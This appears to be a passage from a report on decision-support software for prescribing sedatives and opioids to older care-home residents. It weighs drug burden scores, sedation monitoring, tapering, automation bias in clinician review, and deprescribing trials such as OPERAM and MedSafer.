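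| Daily dose | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Half the minimum | 0.33 |
| The minimum | 0.50 |
| Twice the minimum | 0.67 |
| Four times the minimum | 0.80 |

At minimum doses, the invented patient's oxycodone, oxybutynin and sertraline would contribute 0.5 each, for a total of 1.5. Adding lorazepam at its minimum dose would raise the total to 2.0. Stopping oxybutynin instead would lower it to 1.0. Software that displayed both results side by side would give the GP a useful comparison.

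The index is easy to program. *An Ontology-Based Approach to Improving Medication Appropriateness in Older Patients* describes a published list of 156 entries, with drug codes and minimum doses, that a program can match to a prescription. The index doesn't require diagnoses, so it works even when records contain too little information for many STOPP rules.

Its result still depends on which drugs the list includes. If the list leaves out sertraline, the invented patient's score goes from 1.0 to 1.5. *An Increased Anticholinergic Drug Burden Index Score Negatively Affect Nutritional Status* used a web calculator whose main drug classes included benzodiazepines and drugs like sertraline but not opioids. A calculator that left out oxycodone would give the same scores, even though oxycodone is the drug that makes lorazepam most dangerous.

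The choice of d also matters. Hilmer and colleagues used the minimum dose approved by the FDA. *Impact of cumulative exposure to anticholinergic and sedative drugs on cognition*, a French memory-clinic study, used the World Health Organization's defined daily dose, which is an average adult dose. For lorazepam that is 2.5 mg, so a 0.5 mg tablet would contribute 0.17, compared with 0.5 if d were 0.5 mg. The French researchers cite work showing that the two methods are equivalent for comparing countries, but that is less reassuring for one frail woman on a small dose.

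Software that tries to minimise the score would favour stopping a low-dose antidepressant over halving a high-dose opioid, even when the opioid is the greater danger. Halving a drug from four times the minimum dose to twice the minimum lowers the index by only 0.13, while stopping a different drug at its minimum dose lowers it by 0.5. The index also adds up the drugs' scores without accounting for interactions between them. With each drug at its minimum dose, oxycodone with lorazepam scores 1.0, the same as sertraline with oxybutynin, though the first pair is far more likely to stop someone breathing. The index therefore can't replace the hard stop on prescribing opioids with benzodiazepines.

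### Anticholinergic scales and the three-drug limit

Anticholinergic scales are simpler. Experts give each drug a score, usually from 0 for no effect to 3 for a strong one, and the software adds up the scores. Most scales ignore the dose. The experts also often disagree. In *Anticholinergic burden quantified by anticholinergic risk scales and adverse outcomes*, Salahudeen, Duffull and Nishtala (2015) compared seven scales and found that the antipsychotic quetiapine rated high on one, moderate on another and low on two more.

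Rube, Ecorcheville and colleagues tried to settle such disagreements in *Development of the Swedish anticholinergic burden scale (Swe-ABS)* (2023). They took the higher score when existing scales differed by one point, and had four doctors and a pharmacist review the drug when the gap was wider. Furosemide had scores from 1 to 3 on the scales that listed it as anticholinergic, and the panel gave it 0.

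The Beers criteria instead limit the number of brain-active drugs. *The Prevalence of Central Nervous System-Active Polypharmacy in US Nursing Homes* (2026) restates the rule that older people should avoid taking three or more together because of the risk of falls and fractures. The drugs that count are antidepressants, antipsychotics, benzodiazepines, similar sleeping pills such as zopiclone, opioids, epilepsy drugs and muscle relaxants. The invented patient takes two, oxycodone and sertraline, so lorazepam would be her third. Oxybutynin doesn't count.

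The table shows her results on all these measures, with every drug at its minimum dose. The last column shows what they would be if the GP stopped oxybutynin and didn't start lorazepam.

| Measure | Now | With lorazepam | Without oxybutynin or lorazepam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Burden Index, counting sertraline | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Drug Burden Index, not counting sertraline | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
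| Anticholinergic Drug Scale | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Swedish scale | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Anticholinergic Cognitive Burden scale | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Anticholinergic Risk Scale | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Brain-active drugs (Beers) | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Her scores on two of the anticholinergic scales correctly stay the same when she starts lorazepam, which works mainly through GABA and has little or no effect on acetylcholine. But if a company used either scale as its only sedation check, its software would not flag the proposal. The Beers count has the opposite limitation, because it doesn't change when she stops oxybutynin. It can also mislead, because if the GP started lorazepam and stopped sertraline, the count would stay at two and she would pass despite taking oxycodone and lorazepam together.

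The same disagreements appear in real patients. *Anticholinergic burden in community-dwelling older adults* (Rodríguez-Salas, Merchán-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) applied four anticholinergic scales and the Drug Burden Index to 365 people aged 65 and over in Málaga. The share taking a relevant drug was 14.8% on the Anticholinergic Risk Scale and 60.5% on the Anticholinergic Drug Scale. The two measures that agreed most had a Cohen's kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

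Clinicians also cannot convert a score on one scale into a score on another by eye. *A meta-analysis of observational studies on anticholinergic burden and fracture risk* compared two scales in the same groups of patients. One point on the Anticholinergic Risk Scale was associated with a fracture risk 1.33 times as high, and three points on the Anticholinergic Cognitive Burden scale with a risk 1.36 times as high. A GP therefore learns very little from software that displays "anticholinergic score: 3" without naming the scale.

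For a new sedative, the best combination of checks is probably the opioid-benzodiazepine rule, the three-drug limit and the Drug Burden Index, with each drug's contribution shown. An anticholinergic scale is more useful for finding a drug to stop. The software should also combine the results into one message to limit alert fatigue.

### What a high score predicts

People with higher scores fall more often. In *Using the Drug Burden Index to identify older adults at highest risk*, the average index was 1.11 among 312 people who had fallen in the past year and 0.69 among 745 who hadn't. The groups overlapped heavily, with standard deviations of 1.05 and 0.82. A score of 1.5 would put the invented patient above the average for people who had fallen, but many people with high scores hadn't fallen.

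Wilson, Hilmer and colleagues (2012), in *Associations between Drug Burden Index and Mortality in Older People*, summarise earlier findings that a higher index is associated with poorer physical function in older people living at home but not in care-home residents, although residents with a higher index do have more falls. Perhaps so many residents already need help with daily tasks that a drug's contribution to poor function is hard to detect.

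Links with death are less consistent. When researchers have found a link in a whole population, people taking any drug that counted towards the index had 1.29 times the risk of death, and people with polypharmacy had 1.66 times the risk.

None of this shows that lowering a score prevents a fall or a death. Doctors prescribe sedatives and opioids to people who are in pain, sleepless, agitated or dying, and those people would fall and die more often even without the drugs. A fall can also raise the score. The falls in the comparison above happened during the previous year, so someone who fell and broke a hip in March and started oxycodone in April would have a higher score because of the fall. Statistical adjustment removes some of this distortion, but pain and frailty are rarely recorded well enough in medical records to remove it all.

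Sedatives probably still cause some falls, because they impair balance and slow reactions. The effect of stopping them is harder to predict. The patient may fall less, or may sleep badly, have more pain and get up more often at night. Only trials can show which happens, and so far they have mostly measured prescriptions. *Effectiveness of a pharmacist-led deprescribing intervention in older inpatients* reports that hospital pharmacists using a Drug Burden Index calculator lowered patients' scores without any harmful withdrawal effects, but the comparison group was past patients.

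The German PARTNER trial should provide better evidence. Haerdtlein, Bernartz and colleagues (2026), in *General practitioner–pharmacist collaboration to enhance deprescribing of psychotropics, sedatives, and anticholinergics*, plan to recruit at least 352 patients and randomly assign their GP practices and pharmacies to a deprescribing programme or a general medicine check. *Deprescribing* is the planned reduction or stopping of a medicine that does harm or no longer helps. The main measure is a drop of at least 0.15 in the index after six months. Stopping one drug taken at its minimum dose easily achieves that, and halving a dose that is one to three times the minimum is also enough. Falls and quality of life are secondary measures, so the trial could succeed on its main measure without showing that anyone is safer. It also excludes people who can't consent, which would probably rule out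 the invented patient.

### Software that targets sedatives

Two research groups have tested software aimed at these drugs. *The effectiveness of a new generation of computerized drug alerts* (Tamblyn and colleagues, 2012) covered 81 family doctors and 5,628 patients aged 65 and over who took psychotropic medicines, which act on mood, thought or behaviour. Doctors in the control group received ordinary commercial alerts. The others saw a "risk thermometer" showing the patient's estimated risk of injury, which updated as the doctor changed a drug or dose. These doctors reviewed the treatment at 83.3% of visits and changed it at 24.6%.

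The software lowered the risk by 1.7 injuries per 1,000 patients (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.2). The risk at the start was 39.4 per 1,000 a year, so this is a reduction of about 4%, or one injury avoided for about every 590 patients. The benefit was larger for patients at higher risk, which supports using such software in care homes.

But the researchers based the 1.7 on each patient's estimated risk at the end of the trial, not on a count of broken bones. They used a statistical model to calculate that risk from drug doses and from risk factors that no doctor could change, such as age. The trial therefore shows that doctors moved to doses with a lower predicted risk. Whether this reduced injuries depends on whether the model is right about cause and effect, a problem that also affects the Drug Burden Index.

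The NUDGE-EHR trials tested prompts in electronic health records in Massachusetts but did not try to estimate injuries. *Impact of behavioral science-based electronic health record tools on deprescribing* (Lauffenburger, 2026) reports that the first trial compared 14 specially designed prompts with a standard alert and with no alert. The patients were older people who had been taking benzodiazepines or sleeping pills long term. After several months, the researchers kept the five most successful designs. All five included an alert when the doctor opened the patient's chart, and one added a second alert when the doctor came to sign off the drug. An early alert makes sense because a doctor about to sign a prescription has usually made up their mind.

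The second trial tested two designs in another health system. In the *pre-commitment* group, doctors got a message at one visit asking them to discuss the drug's risks, and another at the next visit encouraging them to reduce or stop it. In the *boostering* group, doctors got the encouragement at the first visit and a reminder four weeks later. *Electronic Health Record Intervention and Deprescribing for Older Adults* (2026) gives the results for 1,146 patients, who took a benzodiazepine, a sleeping pill or at least two anticholinergic drugs.

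| | Pre-commitment | Boostering | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one drug reduced or stopped | 36.8% | 34.3% | 26.8% |
| Benzodiazepine users only | 30.7% | 27.3% | 20.4% |
| Deaths | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.8% |

Pre-commitment led to a reduction for about one extra patient in ten, a good result for a message that costs almost nothing to send. For benzodiazepines alone, the advantage of pre-commitment was statistically clear, while the advantage of boostering could have been due to chance. Only 73 patients took sleeping pills, too few to tell whether either prompt worked for them.

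The total quantity of drugs prescribed didn't fall significantly in either group. Lauffenburger suggests that doctors may have replaced one drug with another, or that the estimates were too imprecise to detect a fall. If replacement was common, a patient could count as a success and remain just as sedated. About 14 people died in the boostering group and seven in usual care, a difference that chance could easily explain. Doctors stopped more drugs in the pre-commitment group, which had the fewest deaths, so there is little reason to blame deprescribing.

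The patients in both trials already took these drugs, so the results provide little evidence on how to stop a GP from accepting a first prescription of lorazepam. Most were also younger and healthier than a typical care-home resident. Lauffenburger, Jungo and colleagues have since piloted prompts for people with dementia, a group that earlier research had largely neglected (*Design, implementation, and pilot testing of electronic health record deprescribing tools*, 2025).

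### Watching the first nights

Suppose the GP has treated the physical causes, but the example patient is still severely distressed, and the GP decides that a small dose of lorazepam is the least bad choice. From this point, how she looks and responds is better evidence than the earlier scores, which were all predictions from a list.

Nurses use scales to describe sedation consistently. The Richmond Agitation-Sedation Scale, from intensive care, runs from +4 (violent) through 0 (alert and calm) to −5 (no response even to touch). It suits patients being treated for agitation because it covers both agitation and sedation, so staff can see whether the drug has calmed them or sedated them too much. The Pasero Opioid-induced Sedation Scale is simpler and focuses on dangerous sedation.

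| Score | What the nurse finds | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| S | Asleep, easy to rouse | Acceptable |
| 1 | Awake and alert | Acceptable |
| 2 | Slightly drowsy, easy to rouse | Acceptable |
| 3 | Drifts off in the middle of a conversation | Too sedated: give no more sedatives or opioids, and get clinical advice at once |
| 4 | Little or no response to voice or touch | Emergency |

Dementia makes both scales harder to use. If a patient rarely finishes a sentence even on a good day, staff can't easily tell when she has drifted off in the middle of one, so before the first tablet they need to record how she normally responds. At night, someone also has to rouse her, even though it may upset her, because staff can't tell sleep from sedation just by looking.

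Staff should count her breaths for a full minute. Most adults at rest take 12 to 20, and eight or fewer is an emergency. New snoring or gurgling can mean her airway is narrowing. An oxygen reading from a finger clip helps but can stay normal for a while as her breathing slows, particularly if she is receiving extra oxygen. Naloxone, the antidote to opioids, would reverse the oxycodone but not the lorazepam.

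Lorazepam tablets reach their highest level after about two hours, so a tablet taken at ten in the evening peaks around midnight, when a care home has few staff awake. It would be sensible to check her at eleven, midnight and two, and again before she gets up. In the morning, staff should see whether she can sit, stand and swallow safely before they give her breakfast or another dose of oxycodone. At eight o'clock, 56% of the lorazepam would still be in her body if its half-life were 12 hours, and 77% if it were 27 hours, as in the earlier example of an ageing patient.

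She may become sedated later even if the first night goes well, because the drug accumulates. If she takes the same dose every night, the peak level eventually settles at about 1.3 times the first night's with a 12-hour half-life, and about 2.2 times with a 27-hour half-life. With the longer half-life, the peak has almost doubled by the fourth night. Staff should therefore check her daily for at least a week, and start again after any dose increase or new sedating drug.

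Clinicians should check for new confusion, slurred speech, coughing at meals, falls and days spent in bed as well as sleepiness, since any of these can mean that the dose is too high. If lorazepam makes a patient more agitated, software that reads only "agitated" in the notes might propose a larger dose. Delirium can also make patients still and withdrawn, so a note that a patient "settled well" may be misleading.

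### Why stopping takes longer than starting

The brain adapts to a drug taken daily. Regular benzodiazepine use makes it less responsive to GABA, which restrains brain activity, so stopping suddenly leaves too little restraint. The patient may be sleepless, anxious and shaky, and in severe cases may have seizures or delirium. Stopping an opioid abruptly can cause sweating, diarrhoea, restlessness and a return of pain that is worse than before. Clinicians therefore *taper* these drugs, lowering the dose in steps. Haerdtlein and colleagues also warn against abruptly stopping antidepressants and anticholinergic bladder drugs, so even the invented patient's oxybutynin may need tapering, depending on her dose.

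Withdrawal is especially easy to misread in people with dementia. If a resident's oxycodone is stopped on Monday and she is shouting by Wednesday, her record shows agitation and no sedative. A symptom-driven protocol would propose lorazepam. The correct response would be to restore the previous dose of oxycodone and taper it more slowly.

Clinicians commonly reduce a benzodiazepine dose by 5–10% every two to four weeks. Cutting the current dose by 10% every two weeks roughly halves it in 14 weeks. People who have taken an opioid for more than a year often need an even slower taper, around 10% a month. Someone who has taken lorazepam for only a few nights doesn't need a taper, but dependence can develop within a few weeks of nightly use, which is a good reason to put an end date on the first prescription.

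Software that proposes stopping a drug has to convert these percentages into tablets. If the invented patient takes 10 mg of slow-release oxycodone twice a day, a 10% cut would bring her to 18 mg a day, but the smallest slow-release tablet is 5 mg and should not be split or crushed. The smallest cut she could make with tablets is therefore 25%, from 20 mg to 15 mg. A GP might accept that, or switch her to a liquid that allows smaller steps. If the program rounds the dose without telling the GP, the GP doesn't get to make that choice.

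Doctors may not use a taper even when the software offers one. The prompts in the second NUDGE-EHR trial came with ready-made tapering plans and patient instructions, yet Lauffenburger reports that doctors ordered a taper for only nine of the 1,146 patients and actively stopped a drug for 273. Some of those drugs may not have needed a taper, and some doctors may have arranged one without entering it as an order, so the figures don't prove that any patient came off a drug too fast. They do suggest that software should propose the taper itself, with dates, doses and the symptoms that call for a pause, rather than offer it as an optional extra behind a "stop" button.

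## Clinician review of automated proposals

A proposal that has passed the interaction and sedation checks still needs a clinician to turn it into an order. This review protects the patient only if the clinician would notice a bad proposal and is free to refuse it. Experiments show that people often go along with a computer's mistakes. In some trials with real patients, the intervention led doctors to stop more drugs, but the large trials have not shown that patients then have fewer falls, hospital admissions or deaths.

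### What a reviewer needs

Suppose software drafts an order for lorazepam, 0.5 mg at night, and shows the GP only the drug, the dose and a "sign" button. The GP could catch a tenfold dosing error, but would need more information to judge whether the patient should have the drug at all.

The GP needs the reason for the change, preferably in the words of someone who was there. "Shouted and pulled at her clothes on three nights, bowels not open since Sunday" is more useful than the label "agitation" because it suggests constipation or urinary retention, both of which oxybutynin can cause.

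The medicine list should show where each entry came from and when someone last confirmed it with the care home. Her eGFR should appear with its date and earlier results. If it has been 35 for two years, her kidney function is poor but stable. If it was 50 last month, she may be dehydrated or acutely ill, which could itself explain the agitation.

The same tablet can suit one resident and harm another, depending on their goals of care. If a patient's main pleasure is walking to the garden with her daughter, a sedative that keeps her in a chair does her more harm than good. If she is frightened and in the last days of her life, drowsiness may be acceptable. STRIPA, the program in the Swiss GP trial, did not consider patients' preferences, and Jungo and colleagues suspect that this made patients more reluctant to follow its recommendations.

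A screen that offers only "accept" or "reject" for lorazepam leaves out the best option, which is probably to stop oxybutynin. The GP should see the alternatives just as prominently: stop or reduce another drug, examine the patient first, or wait two days and reassess.

A full STRIPA review in the OPERAM hospital trial took 97 minutes on average, including data entry and a discussion with the patient (Blum, Sallevelt and colleagues, 2021, *Optimizing Therapy to Prevent Avoidable Hospital Admissions in Multimorbid Older Adults (OPERAM)*). At that rate, reviewing all the residents of a 40-person care home would take about 65 hours. The Swiss GPs saw a median of 25 patients a day. A single proposal takes far less than 97 minutes to review, but calling the care home and checking a year of blood results won't fit between two appointments. A practice could at least log how long each proposal stays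 open, because one signed four seconds after it was opened has not been reviewed.

Refusing a proposal should be as easy as agreeing to it, so the software shouldn't demand a typed reason only for refusals. The GP also needs enough authority to make the decision. *The MedSafer Study* (McDonald, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that hospital doctors in another trial, SENATOR, were reluctant to take sole responsibility for an older person's medicines. A GP may feel the same about oxybutynin that a continence specialist started, so the screen should include the specialist's telephone number.

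### A signature, a pharmacist or a meeting

A prescriber's signature is the easiest check to carry out and the hardest to assess afterwards, because the record looks the same whether the GP examined the patient or was rushing through forty tasks in a morning. The prescriber does have the authority to refuse a proposal, and often knows things about the patient that are not in the record.

A pharmacist's review is slower and more systematic. In IMMENSE, a Norwegian trial of 480 patients aged 70 and over, pharmacists joined the teams on two hospital wards. They checked each patient's medicine list, raised problems at daily meetings and telephoned whoever took over the patient's care. Garcia, Omma and colleagues (2024) report in *Investigating the impact of a pharmacist intervention on inappropriate prescribing practices* that, by discharge, the teams had resolved 42.9% of the potentially inappropriate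 medicines present on admission, compared with 27.4% for patients without a pharmacist.

New instances of inappropriate prescribing replaced many of the old ones. The pharmacists' patients had 289 instances on admission and 252 at discharge, about 87 of which must have been new. Some of the drugs counted as new may only have been missing from the admission list. The main trial found no effect on readmissions or deaths.

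A pharmacist who wants to stop oxybutynin usually still has to persuade the prescriber, and both may be unaware of the patient's bowel problems. A joint meeting can solve both problems. *Optimisation of medications used in residential aged care facilities* describes a 2004 trial by Crotty and colleagues with 154 residents of ten Australian care homes. The GP, a geriatrician, a pharmacist, care staff and a representative of the Alzheimer's Association held two case conferences. Prescribing improved by 4.1 points on the Medication Appropriateness Index, compared with 0.4 points under usual care. The index scores each drug for faults such as a wrong dose or no good reason for its use.

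Meetings with the patient can also change what happens after the review. In OPERAM, some patients reasonably wanted to talk to their own GP before agreeing to a change, so the hospital couldn't act. Blum and colleagues also describe a Danish trial of 1,499 hospital patients in which staff held motivational interviews with patients and made follow-up calls to the clinicians who cared for them after discharge. Over 180 days, the rate of readmission was 25% lower than with usual care (hazard ratio 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.90). This is encouraging, although it is unclear whether the interviews or the calls made the difference.

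Rodrigues, Plácido and colleagues (2022) reviewed 47 studies in *Effectiveness of Interventions to Reduce Potentially Inappropriate Medication in Older Patients*. They found that medication review was the most successful approach in hospitals, but the better-designed studies showed no approach to be clearly better than the others. A sensible compromise would be to reserve joint meetings for decisions such as prescribing a first sedative for someone with dementia, and to let a pharmacist or GP handle simpler changes alone.

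### When the advice is wrong

The clinician in the NHS study may have anchored on the model's answers, but the study had no comparison without them. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) made such a comparison in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to each prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system, using a list of medicines for each patient. Every list contained one drug that was clearly dangerous for that patient.

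The system had no alerts for three of the nine patients. For three more, it correctly warned about the dangerous drug. For the other three, it gave no warning about the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

| Share of cases in which students | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
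|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped the students a lot, but they did much worse with wrong alerts than with none, even though they could have looked up the answer. They may have taken the lack of a warning to mean that the dangerous drug was safe, or they may have stopped looking because they thought the safe drug that was flagged was the problem. The experiment can't separate these explanations because whenever the system was wrong, it both missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one.

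These figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that students would miss fewer dangerous drugs than they did without alerts if such software were right for more than 41% of patients. It would have to be right for more than 96% to avoid making students leave out more safe drugs, because they rarely left one out unless a false alert prompted them to. The same program could therefore catch many errors and still deprive patients of useful treatment. The estimate assumes that people trust software equally whatever its accuracy, which is probably untrue.

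When the students overrode correct alerts, they often explained that the drug treated one of the patient's conditions or that the patient already took it, with comments such as "patient usual dose". That reasoning is especially risky for renewals, because the patient already takes every drug being renewed.

Neither interruptions nor longer cases made automation bias worse, but this is weak evidence that the same would hold in a busy surgery. Without alerts, the students did about as badly on the short cases (45.8% missed) as on the long ones (48.3%), so the long cases may not have been hard enough to show an effect. The students also had little experience and were not treating real patients.

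Experience helps clinicians resist wrong automated suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system.

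In another study, cited in *Black Box Warning*, computers had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation from heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with anticoagulants or drugs for heart rhythm. These clinicians did much better than the radiologists, perhaps because a doctor can look at the tracing and feel the patient's pulse.

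Clinicians may trust computers too much, as these results suggest, even though they override most interaction alerts. Signing a completed draft and dismissing a routine alert both save effort. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, students could obey an alert by removing the drug but had to give a reason to override it. A clinician can also dismiss nearly every warning and still assume that a drug without one is safe.

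### Remedies for automation bias

More accurate software would reduce the total number of errors but give people less reason to check, so they would be more likely to miss the errors that remained. Lyell and colleagues cite research showing this effect in people who monitor highly reliable systems.

Researchers, mostly outside medicine, have also tried training people about automation bias, prompting them to verify the output and exposing them to automation failures. Lyell and colleagues concluded in 2017 that these measures achieved little. Part of the difficulty is that some people open the right information and still miss the problem, so a record that the GP viewed the kidney results doesn't prove that the GP took them into account.

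Another approach is to have clinicians write down their own plan before the software shows its proposal. If the GP has already responded to the agitation with "examine her, stop oxybutynin", a proposal for lorazepam will look out of place. This should work better than a reminder to be careful, because it produces an independent opinion to compare with the proposal.

Making a judgment before seeing the software's advice doesn't completely protect a clinician from its errors. Lyell and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPs chose drugs for invented patients and then received computer advice, and wrong advice led some to abandon a correct answer. Judging first also uses up the time that the software was meant to save, and a GP who expects an answer in ten seconds may just write "agitated, await advice" instead of a judgment. Judging first is probably worth the trouble for a new sedative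 or opioid, but not for every renewal of paracetamol.

A practice could also seed occasional known errors among the real proposals, such as ibuprofen for someone on apixaban, and count how many its reviewers catch. A seeded proposal should never become an order, even if a reviewer signs it. The closest remedy that Lyell and colleagues discuss, exposure to automation failures, has had little success, so seeding looks more useful for measuring missed errors than for preventing them.

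Measuring how often a GP misses errors takes many cases. Suppose a GP reviews 1,000 proposals a year, and one in 50 contains an error planted as a test. Even if the GP catches all 20, the upper 95% confidence limit for the true miss rate is 14%. Practices that pooled their results would learn much more, and could use the same method to compare two screen designs.

Making proposals quicker to check may be the easiest improvement. Lyell and colleagues suggest that automation bias depends partly on how complicated it is to verify the computer's output. A GP can check a proposal in seconds if the kidney result, its date and the night staff's note appear next to it, but probably won't check if that means opening three other programs.

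### What reviewed proposals did for patients

In *Reducing Potentially Inappropriate Prescriptions for Older Patients Using Computerized Decision Support Tools*, Monteiro, Maricoto and colleagues (2019) reviewed 16 studies and found that software generally reduced inappropriate prescribing, although several of the differences could have been due to chance. They called for more trials that measured quality of life and harm from drugs.

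Several larger trials have since measured harm to patients, including OPERAM and the Swiss GP trial OPTICA. SENATOR's software, like STRIPA, applied the STOPP/START criteria and flagged major interactions. The Canadian program MedSafer lists drugs to stop, ranks them by risk and adds instructions for tapering. McDonald and colleagues first tested it in hospitals. *Electronic Decision Support for Deprescribing in Older Adults Living in Long-Term Care* (McDonald, Estey and colleagues, 2025) reports a later test in care homes. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for patients whose clinicians had the software.

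| Trial | Patients | What clinicians did | Result for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENATOR | 1,537 in six European hospitals | Followed about 15% of the advice | Adverse drug reaction within 14 days: 24.5% and 24.8% |
| OPERAM | 2,008 in four European hospitals | Carried out 1.16 of 2.75 recommendations per patient | Drug-related admission within a year: 21.9% and 22.4% |
| OPTICA | 323 patients of 43 Swiss GPs | Followed 28% of STOPP and 14% of START recommendations | Average falls at 12 months: 0.2 and 0.2 |
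| MedSafer, hospitals | 5,698 in 11 Canadian hospitals | Stopped at least one inappropriate drug: 55.4% and 29.8% of patients | Adverse drug event within 30 days: 4.9% and 5.0% |
| MedSafer, care homes | 725 in five Canadian homes | Stopped or reduced at least one: 36.4% and 12.7% of residents | Odds of a fall 1.77 times as high with the software |

SENATOR tested the simplest arrangement, in which doctors received one computer-generated report per patient and could use or ignore it. They mostly ignored it, and Blum and colleagues note that readmissions and deaths didn't differ between the groups. McDonald and colleagues suggest in their care-home paper that the reports came at the wrong time and that too few of the recommendations mattered clinically.

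OPERAM added people to discuss the recommendations with the hospital doctor and the patient. Among patients with recommendations, 62.2% had at least one in place after two months. The hazard ratio was 0.95 for a drug-related admission (0.77 to 1.17), 0.96 for a first fall (0.79 to 1.15) and 0.90 for death (0.71 to 1.13). All three ratios slightly favour a benefit, but chance could easily explain them.

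At two months, 41.8% of the intervention group and 42.1% of the control group were taking a drug they didn't need, and the average number of long-term drugs was 11.2 and 11.0, respectively. This comparison between the groups doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the intervention reduced inappropriate prescribing. Doctors in the control group presumably stopped some drugs on their own initiative, and doctors in both groups could start new ones.

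Doctors in OPERAM acted on 39.1% of proposals about benzodiazepines taken for four weeks or more. They acted on only 14.6% of proposals to add a laxative for someone on a regular opioid, which is the change the invented patient needs.

OPTICA left the work to the GPs. Prescribing improved for 43% of their patients and 41% of control patients (odds ratio 1.05, 0.59 to 1.87). The interval is wide enough that the trial could have missed a substantial effect in either direction. Data on how many recommendations the GPs followed come from only seven GPs and 53 patients. GPs most often refused a recommendation because they thought the current drug was helping, the change didn't suit the patient, or earlier changes had gone badly. These can be good reasons, and it would be more worrying if a reviewer never refused.

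MedSafer changed hospital prescribing more than any of the others. Doctors stopped 40.1% of inappropriate sedatives, compared with 20.4% in the control period. Of all the drugs they stopped, 92.8% were still stopped a month after discharge. Yet adverse drug events hardly changed (adjusted difference −0.8 percentage points, −2.9 to 1.4). Patients fell somewhat less often after discharge, but this could have been due to chance (odds ratio 0.76, 0.57 to 1.05).

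The care-home trial is the most relevant to the invented patient. The residents' median age was 84, and 62.7% had dementia. Staff received a report at each routine three-monthly medication review. Every home started without the software and switched to it later, in a randomly assigned order.

The raw difference of almost 24 percentage points in that trial overstates the software's effect. Hardly anyone had a drug stopped in the first three months, when no home had the software, and by the last three months every home had it. A fairer comparison is between homes with and without the software during the same period. In the second period, 18.9% of people had a drug stopped in homes with the software and 14.5% in homes without it. In the third, the figures were 17.6% and 10.5%. After adjusting for time and other differences, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 1.58 (1.07 to 2.34), compared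 with 3.9 from the raw percentages.

The increase in falls is worrying (adjusted odds ratio 1.77, 1.15 to 2.71). McDonald and colleagues suggest that less sedated residents may have moved about more when the pandemic had left homes short of staff. The residents were also several months older by the time their homes got the software. With only three groups of homes, statistical adjustment can't establish what caused the increase. A home that reduces sedatives should plan for residents who are more awake and more likely to get up.

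Jerry Gurwitz and colleagues tested prescribing alerts in North American long-term care in a trial published in 2008. They randomly assigned units in two large facilities, with 1,118 residents, to order entry with or without alerts. Residents had 10.8 adverse drug events per 100 resident-months with alerts and 10.4 without. The rates of preventable events were also nearly identical, at 4.0 and 3.9. The alerts appeared when a prescriber ordered a drug, so they could do little about harmful drugs that residents were already taking.

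Results from smaller studies are somewhat more encouraging. McDonald and colleagues cite a review of deprescribing in care homes in which medication reviews appeared to reduce falls and deaths. That finding comes from a subgroup analysis and covers many kinds of medication review, so it doesn't outweigh the results of the software trials.

### Why health changed so little

The simplest explanation for the lack of clear benefit is that clinicians adopted too few proposals. That fits SENATOR, where they ignored about 85% of the advice, but not MedSafer's hospital trial, where far more patients stopped a drug and the rate of harm stayed the same. *A systematic review of the evidence for deprescribing interventions among older people* describes another hospital trial, in frail patients, in which clinicians accepted 88% of recommendations. That trial found no significant difference in unplanned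 admissions or deaths, though it may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

Even when clinicians adopt many of the software's recommendations, treatment may differ little between trial groups. In OPERAM, clinicians carried out about 42% of the recommendations, yet the intervention and control groups ended up with similar prescriptions. Future trials should therefore judge the software by the difference in treatment between the groups, not by how many recommendations clinicians accepted.

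Short follow-up could explain the results of SENATOR (14 days) and MedSafer (30 days), since the benefit of stopping a sedative may take months to appear. It is less likely to explain the results of OPERAM, which followed patients for a year. Blum and colleagues also describe a general practice trial that followed 3,904 older people for two years and found no clear difference in unplanned admissions or deaths. An analysis limited to those who followed the protocol favoured the software (odds ratio 0.82, 0.68 to 0.98), but people who follow a protocol may differ from those who don't.

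A long follow-up after a single review is a problem because other doctors keep changing the prescriptions. Reviewing patients when their care changes may work better. In another trial by Crotty and colleagues, a pharmacist coordinated the medicines of people moving from hospital into a care home for the first time. The trial had only 110 patients, but Blum and colleagues report that the patients made fewer hospital visits.

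Perhaps there was little harm to prevent in MedSafer's hospital trial, which would be a good explanation for its result. The researchers had expected 15% of patients to have an adverse drug event, but only 5% did. The software led doctors to stop a drug for about 22 more patients in every 100. Even if stopping the drug halved those patients' risk, the overall rate would fall only from 5% to about 4.45%. A simple trial would need roughly 23,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

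This explanation fits OPERAM and SENATOR less well, because more than a fifth of their patients had a drug-related admission or reaction. However, the judges in OPERAM considered only 41% of the drug-related admissions preventable. The researchers had planned that trial to detect a 30% reduction in all drug-related admissions, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

Low-value proposals are the remaining possible explanation, and they were common. The most frequent recommendation in OPTICA was flu vaccination, which made up 17.2% of the total, probably because GPs don't usually record vaccines in the medicine list. MedSafer often proposed stopping docusate, a stool softener that doesn't work but rarely causes harm. *Decision Support Tools in Adult Long-term Care Facilities* describes a system with 39 rules, only three of which led to action on more than 10% of their alerts.

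Trivial proposals are not the only problem. In MedSafer's hospital trial, the software most often flagged stomach-acid drugs like omeprazole, sedatives, gabapentin-type drugs and diabetes medicines. The drugs that commonly caused harm after discharge were anticoagulants, diuretics, opioids and prednisone. Apart from opioids, the two groups overlap little.

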